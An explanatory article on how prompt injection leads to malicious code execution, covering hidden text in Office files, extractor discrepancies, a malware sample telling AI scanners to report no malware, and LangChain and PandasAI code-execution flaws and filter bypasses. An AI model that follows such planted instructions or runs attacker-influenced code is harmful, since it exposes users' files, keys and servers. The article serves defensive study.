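# How prompt injection leads to malicious code execution: generated documents, macros and agent tools

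## How text read by a language model can become running code

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, and companies now build these models into email assistants, coding tools and services that summarise documents. An injection by itself changes only what the model writes. It can lead to malicious code execution when other software runs part of that output as a script, an operating system command or a small program stored inside a document. At worst, the attacker gains remote code execution, which is the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

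The attack got its name in September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation if the text to be translated contained an order to write something else. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term and explained that the attack mattered in practice because developers were already building software that combined a fixed instruction with whatever a user typed and sent the result to the model. Goodside's example is a direct injection, in which the attacker personally enters the hostile text into the application. The attacker is then usually also the user, and no one else is harmed if the only result is a bad translation.

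In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the model reads during its work, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and a different person's request brings it in. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications built for the study, which had search, email and memory tools. In the Bing Chat test, the researchers put instructions in an invisible part of a web page that the user had open. In one mock email client, a single incoming message made the model forward that message to everyone in the address book. In another test, the model fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server each time the user asked a question.

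Greshake and colleagues wrote that retrieved text can act as "arbitrary code". In their experiments, this "code" was English text that the model carried out. Their mock tools returned prepared content and touched no real system, so the experiments showed control over a model but did not show an attacker's programs running on a victim's computer. The closest they came to ordinary code was a test on GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code to programmers as they type. A comment planted in a software package could steer the suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on context and was considerably weaker inside larger programs.

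### One input with no border inside it

A model cannot simply ignore orders that arrive in a web page, partly because of how an application builds the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI's server puts a system message, a list of the available tools and the developer's instructions first, followed by notes about the project and the current folder, and then the user's request. Software converts all of this into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. If the model asks to see a file, the file's contents go at the end of the same sequence.

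Each item carries a label, or role. In Codex the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, and model developers train models to respect such rankings. But the label is itself part of the input, so it influences the next token without strictly limiting what the labeled text can do.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to estimate which role a stretch of text occupied. When they labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model. They then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command fixed and changing only the text around it. The attack worked in 2% of the attempts with the least measured role confusion and in 70%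 of those with the most. These results offer a decent explanation of why role labels sometimes help and sometimes fail, but the classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

There is also an attempt at a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

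$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they never overlap. With no overlap the error is zero; with any overlap at all, some mistakes are unavoidable.

At the model's input layer the overlap is certain, because the word "you" produces the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. In deeper layers, where each word's representation also reflects the surrounding text, including the role labels, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without deriving it. The deeper layers are the ones that matter in practice, so the theorem is better read as a precise statement of the difficulty than as proof that no training could overcome it. It also does not estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

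Experiments have so far found no reliable way to make language models separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Better prompts and extra training did not produce a model that was both reliable and still useful. Those models are old now, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that current practices such as markers around untrusted text, role labels and written warnings are worth having, but that none of them is a hard security boundary. One research design, *ASIDE* (2025), rotates the numbers that represent data, so that a word in a document no longer looks identical to the same word in an instruction. Models with this change scored better on separation, but they still do not guarantee it.

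### What carries over from SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Software uses the language SQL to query databases, and a careless website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data early and add a command, which the database then runs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups both attacks with the buffer overflows of the 1990s, in which excess data spilled into memory that controlled the program. In all three, commands and data share one channel with no structural boundary between them.

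Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with placeholders and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would also accept instructions and data separately. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

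The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the fullest case against expecting a cure for prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to wait for a fix. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored values, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, so it has no such distinction to enforce. Training a model to prefer its instructions, or marking the data for it, tries to add a separation between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one.

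David C suggests a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should assume an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools, and should rely on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. He says prompt injection *may* never be completely fixed, which the evidence supports better than the claim that it never will be.

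The older analogy does work well for the model's output, at the point where another component receives it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines a series of classic web flaws and finds that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already vulnerable, such as a database that runs any query it receives, rather than creating the weakness itself. Developers can still use many of the existing web defenses there if they treat model output as untrusted, as they would data a stranger submits through a web form.

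### How output becomes action

A language model can affect a computer only through the tokens it produces. The software around it, called the harness, builds its input, carries out actions and enforces permissions. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as "read file" and a file name. The developer's program, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, then performs the operation.

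An agent is a language model in a loop of such requests. The harness sends the model the task and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The loop helps an attacker because each result can bring in more hostile text, and because a model already following injected instructions can use the result of a failed command to try another.

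Many applications without such a loop still run what the model writes. A developer may ask the model for a few lines of Python and pass the reply directly to an interpreter. For security purposes, the interpreter is then equivalent to a command tool, even if the developers wouldn't call the product an agent.

### The four links

An attack that ends in running code needs four things in a row:

1. Text from the attacker reaches the model's input.
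2. The model's output changes to suit the attacker.
3. That output arrives at an execution point, meaning any place that treats it as code: an interpreter, a command shell, the macro engine of an office program, or a file that another program will run.
4. The process that runs the code has privileges worth having, such as access to private files, passwords or the network.

Blocking any one of these steps prevents the code from doing harm. The application can refuse documents from strangers. The model can ignore the planted instruction and continue its task. The application can display the reply as plain text, or run the code in a process that cannot access anything valuable. Whether the model ignores the instruction is a matter of probability, for the reasons above. The other defenses depend on conventional software, which engineers can inspect and test, but refusing documents from strangers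 would often make the product useless.

OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also treats these failures separately. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) goes through its 2025 list for language model applications, which has entries for prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency (too much power to act). A team that defends poorly against prompt injection can still avoid code execution by handling the model's output properly and limiting its power to act.

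*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage even if the model obeys no foreign instruction, because the data can end up in the arguments of a tool call. Suppose an agent copies a file name from an email into a command, and the file name contains characters with a special meaning to the shell. The shell may then run part of the file name as a command, even though the model did what its user asked. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would therefore not prevent this kind of attack.

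An injection can do harm without running any code. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a demonstration in which a poisoned document in a user's Google Drive made ChatGPT search for secret access keys when the user asked for a meeting summary. The planted text told ChatGPT to add the keys to the address of an image on the attacker's server, so that requesting the image would send them to the attacker. The attack stole data through tools and image loading without running the attacker's own program on the victim's computer, so defences against code execution might not have caught it.

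### One invoice, three machines

Who is harmed depends on where the code runs. In a hypothetical invoice-summarising service, a company uploads the bills it receives, and a model extracts the supplier, amount and due date. An attacker sends the company an invoice containing instructions for the model, in a form that staff are unlikely to notice.

In the simplest version, the model has no tools and the service shows its reply as plain text. The injection can make the summary wrong, for example by replacing the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and an employee might then pay the attacker. But the attack stops at the third link because no program treats the summary as code.

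Now the developer adds a code interpreter so that customers can ask for totals and charts. The model writes a short script, and the service runs it on its own server. An injected invoice can influence that script, which runs with whatever rights the server process has, possibly including access to other customers' invoices. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* lists this design among the most serious and recurring problems in the team's assessments of AI products. Direct injection is also dangerous here, because a malicious customer can type a request that harms the operator and everyone else on the server. If the script runs in a sealed environment that holds one invoice and has no network connection, the same injection gains the attacker very little. The team prefers to have the application match the model's reply to a short list of permitted functions, which leaves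 no free-form code to run.

In a third version, the service has no interpreter but returns a spreadsheet containing a macro, a small program stored in the document. If the injection has altered the macro, the altered version runs with an accountant's rights when the accountant downloads and opens the spreadsheet, provided the office software allows it. Isolation on the server doesn't protect the accountant, because the server only writes the file. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar delay on websites, where an application saves a report written by a model and a script in the report later runs in another reader's browser.

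The remaining place is an agent's working environment. Suppose the company gives an agent a command shell and asks it to rename the invoices and file them. Its commands might run on an employee's laptop or on a rented cloud machine, and they can reach whatever the harness and the operating system permit there. Those limits may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking outside software to language models, have to supply their own protection. A harmful command planted in an invoice may therefore be blocked in the shell but still run through a connected tool on the same laptop.

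## Where the instructions are hidden

Accounting staff can read every visible line of a malicious invoice and still miss the instructions in it, because the model receives a different version of the file. Staff see the page that Word or Excel displays. The model usually receives plain text that a program called an extractor has copied from the file. The extractor may copy text that Word or Excel doesn't display, and it often discards the colors, sizes and positions that a person sees.

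An application could avoid some of this by sending the model a picture of each page, but most extract the text instead. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that extracting text costs roughly a hundredth as much.

### From file to text

A modern Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files in XML, a text format that labels each piece of content with tags. In a Word document, one of these files contains the body text, while others contain the styles, headers, footnotes and comments. A typical extractor processes the document in four steps:

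1. It unpacks the archive and opens the body text. Some extractors also open the headers, footnotes or comments.
2. It goes through the paragraphs and collects the "runs", which are stretches of text with the same formatting.
3. It joins the runs together and drops most of the formatting.
4. It hands the result to the application, which adds it to the model's input.

Word applies each run's formatting before it draws the page, so it leaves out any run the author has marked as hidden. An extractor that ignores the mark copies the run as ordinary text, and the model receives no sign that the text was missing from the page. Even a hidden fragment can change the meaning of a visible word. Li put a hidden "un" directly before a visible "authorized", and extractors that read hidden text produced "unauthorized".

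In Excel, a cell can contain a formula, the result Excel saved when it last calculated the formula, and a number format that controls what appears on screen. When someone opens the file, Excel recalculates the formula and applies the format. Most extractors can't calculate formulas, so they copy the saved result. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Excel shows 57,299 but the extractor passes on 92,874, a number the attacker saved in the file. The file is valid and opens normally.

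### Places to hide text

The simplest method is to write the instructions in white on a white page or in tiny type, which Word displays but a reader is unlikely to see. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that Microsoft's Copilot for Word strips out font color and size before the model receives the document, so the model reads this text like any other. Li notes that job applicants already hide text in their résumés for AI screening tools to read.

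Office files also have many legitimate places to store text that doesn't appear in the normal view. A spreadsheet can have hidden rows, columns and sheets. A presentation can have speaker notes, hidden slides and text boxes beyond the edge of the slide. Images carry alternative text for blind readers, and most file types carry metadata such as the author's name or custom properties. Extractors differ in which of these they read.

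Attackers can also hide instructions in invisible characters, which don't depend on Office. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes "tag" characters that mirror the Latin letters but aren't displayed by most programs. An attacker can write a whole sentence in them, and it will survive copying into an email, a web page or a source file. In *AI prompt injection gets real*, an article in the security trade publication CSO, Dorian Granoša of the security company SplxAI lists this method alongside tiny fonts and file metadata as ways attackers conceal instructions.

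Code repositories can also contain instructions that don't appear on the formatted page. Programmers usually write project descriptions and issue threads in Markdown, a formatting language that allows HTML comments. Sites such as GitHub leave these comments out of the formatted page, but a coding agent that fetches the source text receives them. Outsiders can often open issues on a public project, so an attacker may not need permission to change any code. OpenText Cybersecurity's *Prompt injection is turning into data exfiltration* describes a related attack called RoguePilot, in which researchers at Orca Security used instructions in repository content to make GitHub Copilot reveal access tokens and other secrets.

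### What extractors pass on

Two studies from 2026 measured how much the text extracted from Office files differs from the displayed page. Liu and colleagues had a language model search the file format's specification for any feature that might make Office and an extractor show different content. The search produced 639 candidates, and they built working test files for 542 of them. They kept a candidate only if Office displayed the harmless text without the planted text and at least one of 13 extractors returned the planted text.

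After the team removed duplicates and cases outside its definition, 21 constructions remained: 12 in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint. The team excluded macros, and also white and tiny text because Office technically draws it. The last column below gives the average share of suitable extractors that returned the planted text.

| Where page and text part | Constructions | Example | Extractors affected |
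|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and displayed values differ | 5 | A number format shows a different figure | 93% |
| An object is suppressed | 3 | A run marked as hidden in Word | 83% |
| Part of the file is out of view | 6 | A hidden sheet or filtered row | 75% |
| Layout is flattened into text | 2 | A value underneath a merged cell | 50% |
| The file offers alternative versions | 2 | A version that Word doesn't select | 28% |
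| A field lies outside the body | 3 | Alternative text on a drawing | 19% |

More thorough extractors are often more dangerous. Microsoft's markitdown, which converts many file types for language models, returned planted text from 17 of the 21 constructions. The simpler python-docx returned it from one of the eight Word constructions, mainly because it skips much of the file. An engineer who switches to a more thorough extractor to stop losing footnotes may let in more hidden text. The choice of extractor matters less in Excel, because most extractors read both visible and hidden cells.

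Liu and colleagues then planted false facts in 210 documents based on real financial reports, ten for each construction. They sent every document ten times to each of four services that accept Office files directly (GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-doc-turbo and GLM 5.2). The services repeated the planted fact in 48% to 76% of the trials. Seven web chatbots, which received each document once, repeated it in 52% to 76%. None of the 840 trials with clean copies produced the false fact, so the models weren't inventing it. These averages weight every construction equally, so they don't estimate how often a real attack would work.

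How a file reached the model mattered more than which model read it. Three Claude models of quite different ability read Office files through the same software, and all three repeated planted facts from the same 16 constructions. GLM's website was vulnerable to five constructions that didn't affect its programming interface, although both advertised the same model. A more capable model will not fix this problem, because it arises before the model reads anything.

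Li reached a similar conclusion with ten extractors and a slightly different approach. He looked for visible content that extractors drop as well as hidden content that they read, and found 12 places of the first kind and 19 of the second. He then built five attacks:

- a false security certification in hidden text
- a pressure limit in a page footer, which many extractors skip
- a total stored as 1,000,000 that Excel displays as $1,000
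- text boxes on a slide that reach the model in the wrong order, so that the client indemnifies the contractor instead of the reverse
- the hidden "un" in front of "authorized"

Li tried each attack ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, and 64% of the 400 trials succeeded. The attacks succeeded in every trial on the Gemini app, but in 22% of trials on Antigravity, a coding agent also made by Google. They succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant and 24% on Claude Code. Antigravity and Claude Code did better because they often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Li used only a few documents per attack, so these percentages could easily change with other files.

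A company can't assume that an extractor is safe just because it passed one test. Apache Tika, a widely used extractor, correctly applied the number format in Li's budget example but returned the planted value in all three display-formatting constructions that Liu and colleagues tested.

Both teams planted false facts rather than instructions, and a model can repeat a false fact simply by relying on the document it was given. The studies are therefore strong evidence for the first step of the attack, in which an attacker's text reaches the model's input without a reader noticing. They don't measure how often a model would follow a command hidden in the same place. That rate could be lower, since developers train models to resist such commands but have no comparable way to stop them from repeating a false number that looks ordinary.

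### Prompts inside macros

Some security tools now give a macro's text to a language model and ask whether the file is malicious. An attacker can add a sentence to the macro telling the model that the file is safe. The macro doesn't have to run for this to work, unlike in the attacks covered in a later section, where Office runs the macro and the macro does the damage. Roberto Enea, a data scientist at the security company Fortra, told CSO that the usual aim is to get malware classified as harmless.

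There is very little public evidence that attackers put malicious prompts in macros. A CSO article, reposted on CISO2CISO, opens by claiming that they are "increasingly" doing so, and it attributes the observation to a study from the security vendor OPSWAT. The announcement of that study, *New Study Reveals Insider Threats and AI Complexities Are Driving File Security* (2025), mentions "embedding prompts in macros" as an example in one sentence and gives no cases or numbers.

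The study itself doesn't support the claim either. Ponemon Institute's *The State of File Security* (2025), sponsored by OPSWAT, surveyed 612 IT and security practitioners in the United States. Their most common worry about malicious content was macro-based malware, at 44%, but this refers to conventional macro malware. The survey included no question about prompts inside macros. Some experts in CSO's article say they have seen such attacks in demonstrations or their own testing, which is plausible, but they name no incident in which an attacker used a macro this way.

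The best-documented related case is a malware sample called Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as a compiled Windows program, rather than a macro, that someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, in June 2025. The program contained an instruction for any AI model that examined it to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction.

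The rest of the program looked unfinished. It collected files such as the user's private login key but only printed them to the screen. The researchers thought it might be an experiment or an isolated component. Hendrik de Bruin, also of Check Point, told The Stack that it was poor malware and notable only because nobody had tried the idea before. More than a year later, Malpedia's *Skynet*, an entry in a malware catalogue, still listed only Check Point's report on it.

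Skynet shows that at least one malware author has tried to use instructions to change an AI scanner's verdict. It doesn't show that the method works, or that it has spread to Office macros. The idea is still worth taking seriously because adding a sentence to a file takes an attacker almost no effort. The obvious target would be a scanner that lets a model overrule its other checks.

### Cleaning files before the model reads them

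Some companies already use content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) to handle dangerous documents. CDR treats every incoming file as potentially malicious, takes it apart, removes elements that break the format's rules or the company's policy, and builds a new file from the rest. In the Ponemon Institute survey, 35% of respondents said their organizations used CDR, and another 31% said they planned to use it in 2026.

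CDR removes any prompt hidden in a macro when it removes the macro, but it can miss text hidden elsewhere. OPSWAT's *How a zero trust philosophy can mitigate threats from Microsoft document macros* explains that the company's product preserves a file's metadata and lets customers keep chosen macros. These features suit a tool meant to remove active content without breaking documents, but metadata and macros can both carry instructions. Li points out that his attack files are valid and contain no malware, so a tool that looks for malformed or active content has nothing to remove.

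A better approach is to compare the page with the extracted text, which a person can do for a single document. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* recommends making a copy and either resetting all the text to the automatic color or exporting it as plain text. This will reveal white text, but it may miss text in places the export skips, and it is impractical for hundreds of invoices.

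An automatic check can't reject every file with hidden content, because many ordinary files contain it. When Liu and colleagues scanned 4,263 public documents, 17.5% contained at least one of their 21 constructions. Sixteen of the constructions each appeared in fewer than 2% of files, which is rare enough for an alert to be useful. The other five, which include hidden columns and alternative text on images, are common in ordinary use. The team suggests, but has not built, a system that would use lightweight alerts for the rare constructions and a closer comparison for the common ones, and would label each piece of extracted text with where it came from.

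Li built a tool called Prism that uses the rules of the file format to compute what Office would display. It drops hidden text, restores footers and applies number formats. This takes about half a millisecond per document. The rules don't specify some things, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. For those, Prism renders the page with two different programs and has a vision model read the images. This takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

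Prism corrected all five attacks. Li generated 28 more documents and gave their text to three models. Text from ordinary extraction misled the models in all 84 answers, and Prism's text misled them in none. When Li ran Prism as a checker on 193 harmless files, it flagged five. These are very good results, but Li designed both the attacks and the defense, and an attacker who knows how Prism works might do better. The fast part doesn't yet handle PowerPoint content or chart text in Excel, and Li leaves the handling of text too small to see for future work.

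Even a perfect version would only ensure that the model reads the same text that appears on the page. An attacker could still write the instruction in ordinary black type, perhaps in the notes field of an invoice, and it would reach the model. A careful reader might spot it, but companies use these services so that staff don't have to read every invoice. The consequences depend on what the service can do. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* warns that ChatGPT's data-analysis feature, which runs code, may treat instructions in an uploaded document as a genuine request and execute a script that the user never asked for.

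## Applications that run the code their model writes

The invoice service with a code interpreter follows a common design. A user asks a question in plain language, a model writes a short Python program or SQL query to answer it, and the application runs the code immediately. The user sees only the result, usually a number or a chart. Nobody reads the code before it runs, and many users couldn't judge it if they did.

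Developers have good reasons to build applications this way. Language models make mistakes in long calculations, and a table with a million rows won't fit in a model's input. A program can add up a column exactly, and the model may only need to know the column names to write it. The developer also doesn't have to predict every question a customer might ask. Setting this up takes very little work, because LangChain, LlamaIndex and other libraries for building on language models offer the whole sequence as a single function.

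### From the question to the interpreter

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, describe the route a request takes through a web application of this kind (RCE stands for remote code execution). If a customer asks which supplier charged the most in March, the steps are roughly these:

1. The web page sends the question to the application's server.
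2. A framework on the server puts the question into a prompt template, which describes the task and asks the model for Python code.
3. The model returns the code as text.
4. The framework hands that text to the Python interpreter, which runs it.
5. The framework collects the result, and the web page displays it.

The fourth step often uses one of two built-in Python functions. `eval` calculates a single expression, such as a sum, and `exec` runs a whole program. Both accept text, and neither checks where it came from. By default the code runs inside the application's process, so it can read the process's settings. Liu and colleagues say most of these applications keep the keys to their OpenAI accounts there.

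An attacker doesn't need to know Python, since the model writes the code. *Generative AI Models*, a 2024 guide to the technology's risks, gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems. A visitor words a "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database, and the site runs that code.

The SQL version works the same way, except that a database runs the model's query. Parameterised queries don't help much because the model writes the command itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot whose database account could read every table and perform any operation. A visitor without their own database access could ask for the user table in ordinary English, and the model would translate the request into SQL. The hostile text can also come from the database. In another of their examples, an attacker claims in a new record that there are no job postings,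 and the chatbot repeats this to the next person who asks about jobs.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw in Langroid, another framework, where the model filled in a structured query plan. One field held a calculation, and the software evaluated whatever the model put there. An engineer looking for places where the model writes code might have missed this field because the output looked more like a completed form.

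A check meant to prevent harm has to happen after the model writes the script and before the server runs it. Suppose an attacker emails an invoice to the company, and an accountant asks the service for the month's total. The model reads the email and writes a script that includes the attacker's addition, and the server runs it. If the application checks only the finished answer, any warning reaches the accountant after the script has run. The warning may help the company investigate, but it can't get back a password that the script has already sent out.

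### LangChain's calculator

An early case was LangChain's LLMMathChain, a component that had a model turn a math word problem into Python and ran the result with `exec`. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, records that prompt injection could make the component execute arbitrary code in versions up to 0.0.131. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's page on the flaw, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

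LLMMathChain needed only numbers, operators and perhaps a few functions such as square roots, but it had all of Python available, including the parts that delete files and open network connections. A small program that evaluated only arithmetic would have returned the same answers to genuine math questions and an error message for any other input.

The problem affected more than one component. Liu and colleagues listed five vulnerable functions in a later version of LangChain, 0.0.232. Four of them ran the model's code without checking it, including the functions for asking questions about spreadsheets and other tables.

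### PandasAI's filter

PandasAI is an open-source library for asking questions about data in plain language. It builds on pandas, a Python library for working with tables. A developer gives PandasAI a table and a connection to a model, and PandasAI uses the model to turn each question into Python or SQL, then runs that code.

Unlike LangChain's calculator, PandasAI inspected the code before running it and restricted which modules the code could import and which functions it could call. In 2023 Liu and colleagues found two ways to run arbitrary code despite these restrictions, and a third flaw that let an attacker read and write files. They still thought PandasAI's developers had shown better security awareness than most.

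NVIDIA's security testers found further problems while reviewing an internal analytics tool that used a library of this kind. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the generated code could reach dangerous functions through libraries that the filter allowed. In Python, a library for handling tables imports other modules, perhaps to read files or communicate with the operating system, and code that uses the library can often reach those modules through it. A filter that allows the table library may therefore allow much more than its designer intended, even if the generated code never imports anything forbidden.

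The filter also relied on the code's text. A Python program can construct a function's name while it runs, so a forbidden name may never appear in the text being checked. NVIDIA's testers hid function names this way and also used the trusted libraries.

In one demonstration, the testers replaced the language model with a few lines of code that always returned the same hostile program. This is a sensible way to test a filter, because it assumes that the injection has already worked and tests only whether the next defense holds. It doesn't measure how often a real model would write such a program. To address that, the testers also built a prompt that got through the analytics tool's topic check and preliminary processing and reached the step that wrote the code.

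NVIDIA reported the problems in June 2024, and in July PandasAI's maintainers released a fix that stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. In November the maintainers confirmed this through CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that worked despite the fix.

The flaw became public as CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as affected. It describes an attacker with access to the chat prompt, so the reported case is a direct injection. An application that puts documents or table cells into the prompt may also be open to indirect injection.

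The maintainers responded with a security setting that has three levels, one of which turns the protections off. They also added an "Advanced Security Agent", which uses a language model to check whether the code is safe. NVIDIA notes that attackers may still get past this check, which is unsurprising since it relies on another model to evaluate text that an attacker has influenced. The more important addition was an extension that runs the generated code in a container, separate from the application. Developers have to choose to use it, so updating the library doesn't by itself guarantee that the code runs in a container.

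### How many frameworks had the flaw

Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to find out how widespread the problem was. It searches a framework's source code for files that mention functions that can run code, such as `exec` and `eval`. It identifies which functions in those files call them, then finds the callers of those functions, and so on until it reaches a function that an application developer would use directly, such as one for asking questions about a spreadsheet.

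The result is a chain of function calls from the user's question to the execution point. LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in under a minute. It doesn't track what happens to the data along a chain, so the researchers checked each one by hand and found that 44 allowed arbitrary code execution. In the other seven, LLMSmith had confused two functions with the same name, the attacker couldn't control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework had other protection. PyCG, an existing analyzer, found only 13 chains and failed to finish on four of the frameworks, including LangChain.

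The published version of the study, presented at a security conference in October 2024, reports 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed attackers to read and write files. Developers had confirmed 17 of them, and 13 had received CVE numbers. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites figures from an earlier version of the study, which reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.

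CVE numbers are an imperfect way to count flaws because the same flaw can receive more than one. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* describes a code execution flaw in Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into SQL. JFrog obtained one CVE number for it, and Tong Liu, who found it independently, received another.

The team then tested 51 web applications and successfully attacked 17, a figure that didn't change between versions. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed SQL injection. A model may falsely report that it ran code and give a made-up but plausible answer, so the researchers began with calculations that it could hardly get right without running a program, such as the hash, or fingerprint, of a random string.

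The attacks gave the researchers full control of the server in 14 cases, and in four of those they could obtain administrator rights. The attacks succeeded against 58% of the applications whose source code was public and 11% of the rest. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team chose the applications. They selected the open-source ones because these used a vulnerable function, but found the others by keyword, and at least nine of those could not run code. The overall success rate of one in three therefore applies to a group chosen for likely weakness and is a poor guide to AI applications in general.

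An attacker who gains control of the server through a single injection can also harm users who never saw the hostile text. On local copies of vulnerable applications, the researchers changed the application's code so that later visitors received false answers. They also showed how to copy the API keys that visitors typed in.

Two of the applications that resisted the attacks ran the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server, so a malicious user could attack only their own browser. If the hostile text came from a document, however, the code would run in the browser of whoever asked about that document, although browsers tightly limit what such code can do.

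### When the model is necessary to the attack

Many security flaws in AI software, such as insecure file uploads, have nothing to do with what a model writes. Ma and colleagues tried to separate these from flaws that depend on the model. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used for AI, and five researchers reviewed them by hand. The team judged that 116 belonged to systems built around language models, and that attacks on only 41 of those had to involve the model. They called the resulting dataset LiLCVE, for "LLM-in-the-loop".

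In 20 of the 41 cases in the smaller group, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written, and in another seven it ran a database query. Of the 41 cases, 51% were rated critical, but the researchers drew their components from the list of a company that pays rewards for reporting flaws, so the sample may lean toward serious flaws.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws. They combined five repair tools with four models, and counted a repair only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. The average success rate was 25.8% for the 41 flaws that involved a model, about 11 percentage points lower than for the other 75. The best combination, a tool called OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, did much better:

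| What the software did with the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Used it to choose or direct a tool | 7 | 2 |
| Displayed it as web content | 4 | 1 |
| Parsed it or passed it to other functions | 3 | 2 |

Code execution flaws were comparatively easy to repair, perhaps because a call to `exec` is easy to find. But the best combination repaired 54% of them and 56% of the other 75 flaws, so the gap may shrink as models improve. The statistical evidence for a gap is also weaker than it first appears. The gap holds when the researchers adjust for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, but the estimate gets smaller when they adjust for all the factors together, and they don't report how uncertain that estimate is.

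The most common failure was a repair that kept the software working but still let at least one attack through. The tests replayed fixed hostile outputs instead of running a live model, so they measured whether the software could handle those outputs safely, which is the part a developer can control.

### Following untrusted data through a program

People had to check LLMSmith's results because one function can call another without passing on an attacker's text. Taint analysis is meant to detect whether that text gets through. The engineer lists the "sources", where untrusted data enters the program, and the "sinks", operations that could do harm with it. The tool marks data from a source as tainted and keeps the mark whenever the program copies, joins or edits that data. If marked data reaches a sink without an adequate check, the tool issues a warning.

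In a traditional web application, a visitor's search term might go into a variable, then into the text of a database query, and then to the database. Each step is a line of code that the tool can analyze. When an application sends an email to a language model and gets back a Python script, the two may not share a single word. The source code contains only a request to the model and a variable for the reply, so the tool can't determine which parts of the reply the email influenced.

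The tool's designer therefore has to decide whether to treat model output as tainted. If the tool treats all of it as tainted, it will produce warnings about applications where no outsider can influence the model, but if it treats all of it as clean, it will miss the attack completely. The right choice can also depend on what the application does with the reply. If the application asks the model whether an invoice has been paid and accepts only "yes" or "no", the attacker may be able to change the answer but can't put code in it.

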